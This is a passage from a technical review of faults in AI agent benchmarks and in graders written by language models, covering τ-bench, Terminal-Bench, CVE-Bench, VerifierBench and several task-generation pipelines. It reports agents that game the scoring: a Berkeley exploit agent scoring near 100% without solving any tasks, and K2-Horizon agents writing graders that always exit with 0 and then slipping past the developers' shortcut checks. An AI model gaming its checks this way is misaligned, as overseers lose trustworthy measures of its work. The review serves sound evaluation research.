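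τ-bench's measure of reliability makes the problem worse. The measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of passing task $i$ on one attempt, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

For an agent that does nothing, every $p_i$ is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing and the agent scores 38% for every $k$. A real agent with a 35% chance of passing each task would score 35% for one attempt but only 1.5% for four. Real agents' chances vary more across tasks, so their scores fall more slowly, but any inconsistency still lowers them. The do-nothing agent therefore compares better with real agents as $k$ increases.

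### Repairs and later versions

UIUC Kang Lab, which developed the checklist, announced a patch in its *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* code repository. The patch stops an agent that does nothing from scoring as high as 38%. The announcement is dated June 2024, probably a mistake for 2025, when the paper came out.

The benchmark's 2025 successor, τ²-bench, can check more than the database. UK Government BEIS, whose software collection includes a version of it, says airline tasks may require the agent to make certain tool calls and give the customer certain information. Either requirement could distinguish a refusal from silence. But if a task's author lists neither, the extra checks pass every response, for the same reason that `all()` returns true on an empty list.

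Yin and colleagues provide some evidence that later tasks are better. For every task in their collection, which includes 32 from τ²-bench, they prepared submissions that should fail, including unfinished ones. τ²-bench's own graders rejected all the submissions for its 32 tasks. But at least 16 of those tasks come from a newer banking domain, so this is weak evidence about the airline tasks. In March 2026 the maintainers released a further version, τ³-bench, with corrected task sets, and according to systems-analysis.ru they now mark the original repository as outdated.

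An agent that says nothing passes the refund tasks, and others had found different faults in the same set of 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL, which runs a public leaderboard for agents, lists known issues in 24 of them on its *Benchmark* page for the original set. The leaderboard's main results now use only the remaining 26. The issues include wrong passenger details in the answer key, vague instructions and requests about dates already past. Some answer keys also require the agent to cancel flights that the policy says it mustn't cancel, so an agent that correctly refuses fails those tasks.

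The listed reasons for removing a task do not include that an agent can pass it without doing anything, so the 24 removed tasks could include all 19 that the do-nothing agent passed, or none of them. If the grader still worked as it originally did, that agent could score anywhere from 0% to 73% on the cleaned set. Running it once on that set would cost almost nothing and would show its actual score.

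### Empty replies and words in a log

WebArena tests agents on copies of websites. For some questions the right answer is "N/A", because the information isn't there or the request can't be met. A language model judges the replies to these questions, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepted an empty reply. In their assessment, an agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the tasks.

WebArena's judge can accept a blank reply. This fault resembles the one in τ-bench, where the grader lacks the evidence it needs, but it is easier to repair. A single line of code could reject blank replies before they reach the judge. That would stop an agent that does nothing from passing, but not one that answers "N/A" to every question. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault and others in how WebArena matches answers inflate agents' scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

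CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications, had a check that is closer to the format-only kind. One type of attack works by making a database pause, and the grader detected it by searching the database's log for a SLEEP command. Because a command can appear in the log without running, an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, whether or not the attack worked. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this led to a 32.5% overestimate of performance.

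The researchers found another fault in CVE-Bench because the results looked too good. One task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server, and agents passed it consistently in trial runs. The agents could reach the server directly, and the grader recorded only that a visit had taken place, not who had made it. After the researchers blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%. They repaired both faults while CVE-Bench was still in development, which is easier than correcting a benchmark after companies have published scores on it.

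### Skipped tests that counted as passes

Yin and colleagues came across empty checks while preparing a study of how well language models write graders, for which they needed reliable graders as a comparison. They began with 267 tasks from seven existing benchmarks and assembled correct submissions, incomplete ones, near misses and attempts to fool the grader. Then they ran each benchmark's own grader on the submissions. Where its verdict differed from the expected one, they checked the task's requirements to decide which was right.

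They excluded 45 tasks because of confirmed faults in the source material:

| Benchmark | Fault | Tasks excluded | Can missing or unexamined work pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | skipped tests count as passes | 35 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench | a browser failure counts as a successful check | 1 | yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | misread test output, and full credit for an empty report | 3 | yes |
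| BFCL | answer key conflicts with the rules on default values | 5 | no |
| Terminal-Bench | repeated runs give opposite verdicts | 1 | no |

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. Its graders run tests with pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and a parser determines from pytest's output which tests passed. The parser counted skipped tests and expected failures (XFAIL) as passes.

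A test for the customer task shows how this could go wrong:

```python
def test_top_customers():
    if not os.path.exists("top_customers.json"):
        pytest.skip("no output file")
    data = json.load(open("top_customers.json"))
    assert set(data) == expected
```

The test correctly fails if the agent writes the wrong names, but if the agent writes no file, pytest skips the test and the parser records a pass. A developer who reviewed this file alone could easily approve it, because the comparison in the last line is sound and the fault lies in how the test and the parser work together.

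A grader shouldn't count a skipped test as a pass, because a test that didn't run provides no evidence about the submission. The mistake is understandable, since skipped tests are usually harmless in ordinary software development. A programmer running the suite on Linux might skip a test that only makes sense on Windows, and pytest doesn't treat the skip as a failure.

Yin and colleagues confirmed the fault by reanalysing recorded test output. They found 248 records of false passes, covering 190 different submissions that they had constructed across the 35 tasks. They don't report how often the parser gave false passes to real agents, so the effect on Terminal-Bench's published scores could be large or negligible. An agent that did nothing would pass all 35 tasks only if pytest skipped or excused every test that the agent would otherwise fail.

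The browser fault affected a task called filter-js-from-html. The grader opened the submitted page in a browser and checked for an alert, a pop-up window that would appear if unwanted code was still running. If the browser failed to start or timed out, no alert appeared, and the grader treated the page as clean. A check for the absence of something needs proof that it can detect that thing. Here the grader could first open a page known to trigger an alert, and give no verdict if it doesn't detect one.

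Yin and colleagues excluded three tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. All three concern Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The parser read the characters `<-` in the test output as a test's status, and the scoring code gave full credit when there were no tests to count. Together, these errors let a submission that changed nothing pass. The researchers checked each task in three separate runs.

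The other six tasks were excluded because their graders were unreliable, though these graders do check the work itself. In five tasks from BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, the answer key contradicted the task's own rules about when an agent may leave out a default value. In the sixth, from Terminal-Bench, the reference solution passed some of its 27 valid runs and failed others.

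Excluding a faulty task from a new collection doesn't fix it in the old one, so anyone who trains or tests agents on a copy of Terminal-Bench or SWE-bench Verified should check whether it still has these faults. Submitting an unchanged environment would expose the Astropy errors. Giving the parser a report in which pytest skipped every test is an equally easy check.

### How far the numbers generalise

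An audit can prove that a fault exists and sometimes measure how much it changes a score. It usually can't establish how common such faults are, because auditors don't choose their targets at random. Zhu and colleagues began with 78 benchmarks that major AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards at conferences. They narrowed these to 17 agentic benchmarks, then chose ten with public code that were popular and covered a range of capabilities. This sample can't show whether popular benchmarks are better built than obscure ones or have just had more people looking for their mistakes.

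The fault rate in Yin and colleagues' results depends heavily on what is counted. Of their 267 tasks, 39 (14.6%) had a fault that could let missing or unexamined work pass, but 36 of those came from Terminal-Bench. Without that benchmark, the figure is three of 230 (1.3%). Counted by benchmark, two of seven (29%) had such a fault. Thirty-five of the exclusions come from one decision in one parser, so they are closer to one mistake than to 35.

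The 37 Terminal-Bench tasks all have names that begin with a digit or a letter from *a* to *f*, from 3d-model-format-legacy to fix-git. This suggests that Yin and colleagues also took these from the start of an alphabetical list rather than picking them because they looked suspicious. That makes it more likely that the fault extends to the rest of the benchmark, particularly if all its tasks use the same parser.

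Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. This often-cited figure applies only to the audited problems, so the share for the whole benchmark may be different. A flawed test may also reject good work rather than accept bad work.

Audit results also depend on what the auditors try. The Berkeley team that Buntz writes about examined eight influential benchmarks in April 2026, using an agent designed to exploit the scoring system. Without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100% or close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Zhu and colleagues had given GAIA full marks for outcome validity, but the two results are compatible because a grader can compare answers properly and still be open to an agent that sets out to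 defeat it. The Berkeley scores are mainly evidence about how well benchmarks protect their graders from attack, so they can't be counted as further evidence that graders pass honest but empty work. The Berkeley audit and Yin and colleagues' screening also aren't fully independent, since Hao Wang and Dawn Song worked on both.

The audits could also have missed faults, since an agent that does nothing often won't expose a format-only grader. Yin and colleagues used a much wider range of submissions, but they note that a grader can agree with their labels even when the labels are wrong. Some benchmarks did well in the audits. Zhu and colleagues found no fault in either kind of validity in Cybench, a set of security challenges in which the agent has to find a specific, hard-to-guess answer.

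### Who wrote the faulty graders

These audits provide limited evidence about graders written by language models, because the auditors rarely establish who wrote the code. Zhu and colleagues note that people checked τ-bench's expected results by hand, but they don't say who wrote the code that compares the databases. Two human annotators supplied WebArena's answers. A language model mistakenly accepted blank replies, but it was judging each reply directly rather than writing a grader. SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the projects' own repositories, where developers wrote them for ordinary use, but the faults that Yin and colleagues found were in the code that reads and scores the results. They don't say who wrote that code, or who wrote Terminal-Bench's parser and browser check. It is also unclear who wrote the two faulty checks in CVE-Bench.

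Careful human checking evidently doesn't rule out these mistakes. The τ-bench annotations were checked by hand, and they were correct, since the database should stay the same when the airline refuses a refund. To catch the problem, the checkers would have had to ask what else could leave the database unchanged.

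## Measurements of graders and tests written by language models

The audits could rarely establish who wrote a faulty grader. Controlled studies avoid this problem because researchers have a language model write the tests or the grader, then run them on submissions whose correct verdict is already known. The two main studies appear to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that a dummy program with no real functionality could pass nearly a fifth of the tests an agent wrote. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write graders for agent tasks, and the graders were much worse at accepting correct work than at rejecting incorrect work.

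### Tests that a dummy program passes

In ProgramBench, the agent that writes the tests can run the original program any number of times. It tries an input, observes the output and writes an assertion that a correct copy must produce the same output. It also measures line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, and adds more tests to reach the lines they missed.

This produced large suites, which executed 79.7% of the lines on average across 100 projects, against 56.8% for the projects' own suites. But coverage doesn't measure how much a test checks. The `--help` test that checks only the exit code still executes all the code that prints the help text. The coverage target may have encouraged such tests, since running another command can raise coverage whether or not the test checks the output, but Yang and colleagues don't investigate this.

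They measured the problem with the dummy pass rate, the share of a suite's tests that the dummy passes. The mean rate fell from 18.5% to 3.7% when the agent had to revise tests that the linter flagged and got feedback from running its tests on the original program and on the dummy. Some of these tests may not be the model's own work, because the agent also collected existing tests from the projects, which supplied about a fifth of the tests in the finished benchmark.

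Both rates are for the suites before the final step, in which Yang and colleagues discard every test that the dummy passes. The dummy they used therefore passes no tests in the finished benchmark, though another dummy might. The final step removed tests from 24 of the 200 tasks. If 3.7% were the mean over all 200, the dummy would have passed an average of about 31% of the tests in those 24 tasks. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the feedback eliminated suites in which a large fraction of the tests were trivial to pass, so the mean may come from a different set of tasks.

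A rate of zero doesn't prove that the remaining tests check content, since the dummy, like other null submissions, can fail a format-only check. The rate also depends on whether the dummy always reports success or always reports an error, because it passes tests that expect only that result. One of the good tests in ProgramBench, for the compression program zstd, checks only exit codes but fails any program that always returns the same one. It compresses some random bytes and confirms that zstd's integrity check succeeds, then overwrites one byte in the middle of the archive and confirms that the check now fails.

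### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

The effect of vacuous tests depends on how the benchmark combines the results. ProgramBench's main measure is the share of tasks in which a model's program passes every test. Yang and colleagues also report the average share of tests passed, which gives partial credit.

If a dummy program passes 18.5% of a suite of 770 tests, the median size in ProgramBench, it passes about 142 tests and fails the other 628. Under partial credit it scores 18.5% for doing nothing, but it fails if a program must pass every test.

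Partial credit also raises the scores of real programs. Let $w$ be the share of vacuous tests and $s$ the share of the remaining tests that a program passes. If the program passes all the vacuous ones, its score is

$$s' = w + (1-w)\,s$$

GPT 5 mini, the weakest of the nine models in the study, passed 15.9% of the finished tests on average. Adding enough vacuous tests to make up 18.5% of each suite would raise that to about 31%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average, would go from 52.0% to about 61%. The gap would shrink from 36 points to 29, but the order would stay the same, because the new score $s'$ always rises with the original score $s$. Someone who uses the benchmark only to rank models could therefore overlook many vacuous tests.

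The same formula suggests that the feedback did more than remove vacuous tests. On the same tasks, four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the suites written with feedback. Cutting $w$ from 0.185 to 0.037 while leaving $s$ unchanged lowers a score by $0.148\,(1-s)$, which is at most 14.8 points, and 7.4 points for a program that passes half of the remaining tests. Most of the added difficulty must then come from tests that a dummy already failed but a half-working program could pass.

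Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to stricter assertions and cite the unchanged ranking of the four models as confirmation. Stricter assertions are the likely cause, given what the linter flags, but the ranking is weak evidence. Tests of more obscure features would also lower every score and would probably still leave the strongest model first.

### Graders for 222 agent tasks

VerifierBench tests the whole grader rather than each assertion in it. A model receives the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, and writes one program that returns pass or fail. The model doesn't see a reference solution, but it can test its grader on submissions it writes itself. For some tasks it can also run code in the environment, up to 20 times in some of the runs. Yin and colleagues then freeze the grader and run it on hidden submissions.

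The 222 tasks are those that remained after the researchers excluded tasks with faulty source material. In 95, the grader examines function calls and their arguments. In 80, it examines the agent's interactions or the state they leave behind, and in 47, a change to a code repository. There are 4,993 hidden submissions:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | 222 |
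| Correct, with a different presentation | pass | 840 |
| Correct, by a different method | pass | 504 |
| Unfinished or initial outcome | fail | 222 |
| Part of the work missing | fail | 999 |
| Near miss, such as one wrong value | fail | 907 |
| New fault or side effect | fail | 501 |
| Attempt to fool the grader | fail | 798 |

All 19 models worked in the same harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. True positive rates ran from 21.1% to 70.2%, and true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model was better at rejecting than at accepting. Five of them show the range:

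| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate | Sum minus 100 | Ordinary errors accepted, of 2,629 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 390 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 311 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 35 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 105 |

Ordinary errors are all the wrong submissions except attempts to fool the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted the fewest, 35 (1.3%), and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted the most, 390 (14.8%). The two models had almost the same overall score, but Claude Opus 4.8's graders also recognised more of the correct work.

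A grader can have a low true negative rate without accepting much bad work, because Yin and colleagues count a crash or timeout as an error whether the submission was right or wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest true negative rate, 79.2%, but its graders accepted only about 10% of the wrong submissions. Much of the remaining shortfall from 100% came from graders that gave no valid verdict.

VerifierBench doesn't measure how often a model-written grader passes an agent that did nothing. The closest cases to a null submission in its collection are 222 unfinished outcomes, but Yin and colleagues pool these with the other ordinary errors and don't report a separate acceptance rate. They could find that rate by splitting the existing totals. GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted 35 ordinary errors in total, so they accepted at most 35 unfinished outcomes, or 16%. For 11 of the 19 models, the total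 is above 222, so the published numbers can't rule out that these models' graders accepted every unfinished outcome, though this is unlikely.

### The profile-update task

One of the function-call tasks shows how a grader can check real content and still accept most of the wrong submissions. The agent has to change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email address alone. Yin and colleagues compared three models' graders on the same 24 submissions, six of them correct:

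| Grader written by | Correct submissions accepted | Wrong submissions rejected | Sum of the rates minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 6 | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 18 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 18 | 89 |

Claude Opus 4.8's grader checked that the location had changed but didn't adequately check that the other fields had stayed the same. With invented data, a simplified version of this mistake would be:

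```python
def grade(profile):
    return profile["location"] == "Lisbon"
```

This accepts a profile with the right location and a blank name. A grader that also protects the other fields would compare the whole profile:

```python
def grade(profile):
    return profile == {
        "name": "Ana Reis",
        "email": "ana@example.com",
        "location": "Lisbon",
    }
```

The simplified grader does test something, because an agent has to find and change the right field to pass it. It would correctly reject an agent that did nothing and accept the reference solution. It gives the wrong result only when a submission makes the requested change but also damages something else.

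If 30% of submissions were correct, one that passed a grader with Claude Opus 4.8's rates on this task would have a 39% chance of being correct. With Kimi K3's rates, the chance would be 79%. These values depend on the mix of wrong submissions. An agent that seldom touches the name or email would rarely produce the errors that Claude Opus 4.8's grader missed, so a pass would be stronger evidence that its submission is correct. Kimi K3's two errors amount to one error, since the same repeated function call appears in two categories of the collection.

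GPT-5.6 Sol's grader made the opposite mistake. It tried to parse the profile, a string, as structured data, and when parsing failed, it rejected the submission without checking the location. It rejected all 18 wrong submissions, but that doesn't show whether it could recognise a wrong profile.

### Graders that reject everything

Many graders in VerifierBench rejected every submission for their task. Yin and colleagues analysed stored records for nine models and found that these graders accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. So the low true positive rates come mainly from these graders, rather than from graders that were slightly too strict.

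The researchers also generated a separate set of graders with GPT-6 Astra under four conditions, using two harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. In each condition, between 68 and 75 of the 222 graders rejected everything. The published rates make it possible to calculate how the others performed. A grader that rejects everything contributes 0% to the average true positive rate and 100% to the average true negative rate. Removing those contributions gives:

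| Harness and effort | Graders rejecting everything | All graders: true positive / true negative | The rest: true positive / true negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, low | 75 | 64.0% / 95.0% | 97% / 92% |
| Pi, high | 70 | 66.8% / 92.7% | 98% / 89% |
| Claude Code, low | 68 | 67.2% / 93.3% | 97% / 90% |
| Claude Code, high | 70 | 66.6% / 92.6% | 97% / 89% |

Without the graders that reject everything, the pattern reverses. The remaining graders wrongly reject 2% to 3% of correct submissions and wrongly accept 8% to 11% of incorrect ones. Removing graders that accept nothing necessarily lowers the first rate and raises the second. But a developer with a reference solution would remove the same graders, because they reject it. The remaining graders are therefore the ones that would reach a benchmark or training set, and they err towards leniency. The calculation covers one model, so the result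 may not hold for the others.

To find out why graders reject everything, Yin and colleagues read 16 graders with conditions that the task didn't justify. One grader, for a task about closing a credit-card account, rejected any submission that used a tool outside a permitted list. The list left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. All nine correct submissions made that query, and the grader rejected them all without running anything in the environment.

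Another grader, for a fault in the web framework Django, rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. Django keeps ordinary source code in one of these files, and all four correct patches changed it. The model had tested its grader on a patch to a different file, which passed as expected. Under another harness, the same model wrote a grader that accepted all four patches and still rejected all ten wrong ones, so catching the wrong patches didn't require the ban.

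For eight of the 16 graders, the model never saw a correct submission pass before it finished, and it said so in its final message. In some cases it had used up its 20 executions. More reasoning made running out of executions much more common. With the Pi harness, GPT-6 Astra ran out on 4 of the 127 tasks with an environment at low effort and on 77 at high effort. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, the high-effort run used up its executions before writing the first version of the grader. The researchers picked these 16 graders to explain failures, so the proportions among them don't show how common each cause is.

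### Assertions that follow the code

Research on unit tests, which each check one small part of a program, is older and more extensive. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 publications. It concludes that feedback from compiling and running tests helps models write tests that run, but that the effect on the correctness of assertions and on fault detection varies between studies. This is to be expected, since a test can compile and run without checking anything meaningful. Only 83 of the publications reported explicit results on whether the tests compiled or ran, how much code they covered, or what faults they caught.

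Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked whether a model's assertions reflect what a program should do or merely what it does. They gave models a Java method, the beginning of a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Sometimes they had first put a fault into the method. The right answer didn't depend on that, because a correct assertion states the intended result. When the prompt included the whole class and its documentation, the models answered correctly this often:

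| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |

Every model was less likely to recognise a correct assertion when the code contained a fault, by 7 to 16 points, because the models were partly judging the assertion against the code. A model that sees a faulty solution while writing a grader may therefore write the fault into the expected answer. This can't happen in ProgramBench, where the original program is correct by definition, but it can happen when a developer uses an agent's earlier output as the reference.

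Meaningful names helped the models in some of the tests. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of tests and variables in developer-written code with labels such as `test0` and `var1`, the models' recognition of assertions fell by up to 15.4 points. A model evidently uses names like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` as clues to the intended behaviour.

In mutation testing, the models' assertions caught slightly more faults than those from EvoSuite, an established tool that records what a program currently does and asserts that it will do the same in future. The models' score was up to 2.96% higher, so this experiment doesn't show that they wrote mostly empty assertions. The models are now several generations old, and the exact numbers probably don't apply to current ones.

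*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic, 2026) shows that a judge can have high accuracy while passing nearly everything. The paper examines trained models that predict whether a test will pass, without writing an assertion. An earlier model, SEER, was 86.72% accurate on projects outside its training data but caught only 2.95% of the failing cases. Failures made up 9.1% of the data, so a predictor that always answered "pass" would have been 90.9% accurate. The share of failing cases SEER caught and the share of passing cases it passed add up to slightly less than 100%, which makes it marginally worse than a constant verdict on the measure that Yin and colleagues use.

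Zhao and colleagues trained a replacement that gave more weight to failures. It caught 23.3% of them, which they consider still too low for dependable use. All the failures in the unseen projects came from deleting the code that handled an expected exception, so the result may not apply to other faults.

### Why one study finds leniency and the other strictness

The findings conflict partly because Yang and colleagues count individual tests, while Yin and colleagues count the verdicts of whole graders. When a submission has to pass every check, the effects of over-strict checks add up, while a vacuous check does little harm.

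Suppose a model writes checks of which 18.5% are vacuous and 5% wrongly reject a correct submission, and that these errors are independent:

| Checks in the grader | Chance that a correct submission passes them all | Chance that every check is vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 36% | practically zero |

The 5% figure is invented, and real errors aren't independent. A grader can also accept bad work without being entirely vacuous, as in the profile-update task. Even so, the same model could look lenient if you count tests and strict if you count verdicts.

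The studies also differ in which errors they could observe. Yang and colleagues could measure leniency but hardly any strictness, because they revise or discard any test that the original program fails and define correct behaviour as whatever that program does. Requiring an exact error message may be excessive, but a model can find the message by running the program. They also checked all 200 tasks for tests of undocumented options and found none.

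One possible explanation is that models err towards leniency when they can run a known-good program while writing a grader, and towards strictness when they can't. This is an inference, since neither study gave the same model the same tasks with and without such a program. A VerifierBench task in which a customer wants to exchange a pair of earbuds gives it some direct support. In one harness, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange in the shop's environment and recorded the resulting state. Its grader accepted all nine correct submissions. In the other, it couldn't run the commands it needed to test its work. It worked out the expected exchange by reasoning, and its grader accepted none of the nine. Both graders rejected all eight wrong submissions.

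Other results count against the explanation. Here are the average rates of the 19 models on each type of task in VerifierBench:

| Task type | Environment to run code in | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | no | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | yes | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code | yes | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The function-call graders could not run anything, yet they accepted far more correct work than the others, and for eight models they were better at accepting correct submissions than at rejecting wrong ones. Being unable to run anything therefore does not seem to make models strict. The tasks probably account for the higher acceptance, because an instruction and a list of functions often nearly determine the right call, whereas many different patches can repair a fault.

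Testing a grader doesn't guarantee that it works. In a task about cancelling bookings, GPT-5.6 Sol's grader in one harness passed the model's own correct example but rejected all seven hidden correct submissions because they used a different text format. The model's example used the format its grader expected, so it couldn't reveal the fault. In another harness, the same model's grader accepted all seven, even though the model had never managed to run that grader.

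Results also depend on the model. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, all four models received the same information and none could run the code. When the code was correct, Codestral was better at accepting correct assertions than at rejecting wrong ones, while the other three models were better at rejecting wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ProgramBench's tests and isn't among the 19 models in VerifierBench, so some of the difference between the studies could be a difference between models.

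A narrower version of the explanation fits the evidence better. It holds that the important factor is whether an independently correct submission has to pass before anyone accepts the grader. That requirement removes graders that reject everything, but not graders that accept too much. This version fits ProgramBench, where the original program serves as the correct submission, and the GPT-6 Astra graders that remain after those that reject everything are removed. It is also consistent with the booking task, where the model had no independent example.

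Researchers could test the narrower explanation directly with what VerifierBench already contains. Each model would write two graders per task, one with a reference solution and one without, and both would be scored on the hidden submissions other than that solution. If the explanation is right, the reference solution should raise the true positive rate sharply and leave the lenient graders as lenient as before.

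## What environment-building pipelines report about their admission checks

Requiring a reference solution to pass is one of several *admission checks*, the tests that a generated task and its grader must pass before anyone uses them. Most public knowledge of these checks comes from developers describing their own pipelines. These accounts are good evidence that a fault occurs or that a safeguard is practical, but poor evidence of how common the fault is, because developers choose what to report and outsiders rarely see the rejected tasks.

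The pipelines use four kinds of admission check. The table applies them to three graders for the customer task, assuming that a pipeline using one check also uses those above it.

| Admission check | Grader always returns `True` | Grader accepts any JSON list | Grader compares the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader runs | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| The reference solution passes | admitted | admitted | admitted |
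| The unsolved environment fails | excluded | admitted | admitted |
| Wrong submissions fail | excluded | excluded | admitted |

### Graders that run

In *SCALECUA*, 94.5% of the generated graders for computer-use tasks execute. When the developers removed one part of the pipeline at a time, that share fell to 62.3% without the model that reviews each task, 78.1% without the model that repairs faults, and 86.2% without a rule-based validator. Review and repair evidently help to produce code that runs. But a function that always returns `True` also runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they help to produce graders that can distinguish correct results from incorrect ones.

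The pipeline runs the code, has one model review the grader's logic, and has another try the task in a live environment to see whether the goal is reachable and the grader judges the result correctly. The main text doesn't mention a run in which the grader must reject an untouched environment or a wrong result.

The developers also had an expert judge ten attempts per application, and the graders agreed with the expert 82.5% of the time. This agreement rate is better evidence than the execution rate, but it doesn't separate wrong passes from wrong failures. If 80% of the attempts had succeeded, a grader that always returned `True` would have agreed with the expert 80% of the time.

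Another filter, meant to control difficulty, also catches some empty graders, apparently by accident. Before training, the model attempts every task, and the developers drop tasks with pass rates outside a range such as 10% to 90%. This removes graders that accept everything, since their pass rate is 100%. A format-only grader can survive if the agent often fails to produce the format. For example, if an agent saves a file in only half its attempts at a long task, a grader that checks only for the file will have a pass rate of 50%, and the task's difficulty will look ideal.

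*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) relies almost entirely on the execution check. GPT-5 invents small machine-learning research tasks, each with starter code, an evaluation script that returns a score, and usually a public dataset, and then attempts each task once. The pipeline admits a task if the attempt raises no error and the score is a finite number, so a task whose script gave every submission 0.5 would qualify.

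Later results limit how many scripts could always give the same score. GPT-5 attempted each of the 555 admitted tasks up to 256 times and beat the starter code at least once on 360 of them, so the scores on those tasks do vary. On another 123, it produced valid solutions but no improvement. This group would include any tasks whose score never changes, along with tasks that are simply difficult. One filter that Cai and colleagues apply before training keeps only attempts that beat the starter code. It would remove attempts on tasks with a constant score, but it wouldn't remove a script that rewarded the wrong thing.

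### Reference solutions that pass

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that adapts existing command-line tasks to the model in training. The pipeline makes a task harder if the model nearly always passes it and easier if the model nearly always fails. A language model then rewrites the instruction, data, reference solution, tests and software environment together. After some static checks, the pipeline builds the environment, runs the reference solution and admits the task if the solution gets a reward of 1 from the tests. The published procedure does not include running the tests on an unsolved environment or a wrong answer.

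Wu and colleagues accurately say that this reward certifies "internal task consistency". It shows that the solution passes the tests. But one model writes both, and any solution passes if the tests accept everything.

The check also raises the share of vacuous graders. Suppose a model writes 1,000 graders, of which 100 are vacuous. All 100 accept the reference solution. If 60% of the other 900 accept it, 540 of them remain. Vacuous graders then make up 15.6% of the 640 left, up from 10%.

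More generally, let $v$ be the vacuous share before a check, $a_v$ the proportion of vacuous graders that clear it, and $a_s$ the proportion of the others that do. The share afterwards is

$$v' = \frac{v\,a_v}{v\,a_v + (1-v)\,a_s}$$

The share falls only if $a_v < a_s$. For the reference check, $a_v = 1$, so the share cannot fall.

The 60% figure is invented, but it is close to what researchers have measured. About a third of the graders that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Yin and colleagues rejected everything, so at most about two-thirds would have passed the reference check. The check is still worth having, since a grader that rejects correct work is useless, but it can't screen out vacuous graders.

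Checking that a task is feasible has the same limit. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 synthetic websites and looked for broken links, contradictory data and tasks that nobody could complete. A program evaluates each task's completion condition on the site's internal state. Their pipeline repairs a site until every task has a sequence of actions that satisfies its condition, which raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. A task whose condition was already true at the start would count as feasible, because any actions that left the condition true would satisfy it. Every defect that Zhang and colleagues define makes a site invalid or a task impossible, and none covers a task that is already complete.

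### Unsolved environments that fail

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes several pipelines with stricter checks. One turns GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, into coding tasks. An agent sets up the software environment and writes a script to grade the result. The pipeline admits the task only if the script fails on the original code and passes with the reference change in place, a condition developers call *fail-to-pass*.

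The check excludes graders that accept everything and graders that accept nothing, but it doesn't exclude graders that check only format. In the customer task, the grader that accepts any JSON list rejects the untouched folder because `top_customers.json` doesn't exist yet, and accepts the reference solution because it writes that file. The grader meets both requirements of the check without using the order data.

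*K2-Horizon* reports that its agent exploited this in early runs, often writing scripts that just exited with code 0 because that was easier than running a real test suite. A script that always exits with 0 shouldn't meet the fail-to-pass requirement, since it would also succeed on the original code, and the report doesn't explain how those scripts got through. Other shortcuts it describes would meet the requirement. For example, a script that checks only whether the patch files exist fails before the patch and passes after it.

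The developers responded by checking the scripts for known shortcuts, such as searching the reference patch for text, relying on a list of changed lines, and discarding the test command's exit code. The agents got around these checks with custom commands and code embedded in the script. The developers then added a language-model judge that reads both the script and a record of its execution. The judge must confirm that a recognised test program ran, that the verdict came from real assertions, and that the original and patched code gave different results. This seems reasonable, since the execution record gives the judge something to check the script against. The report gives no figure for how many empty scripts the judge misses.

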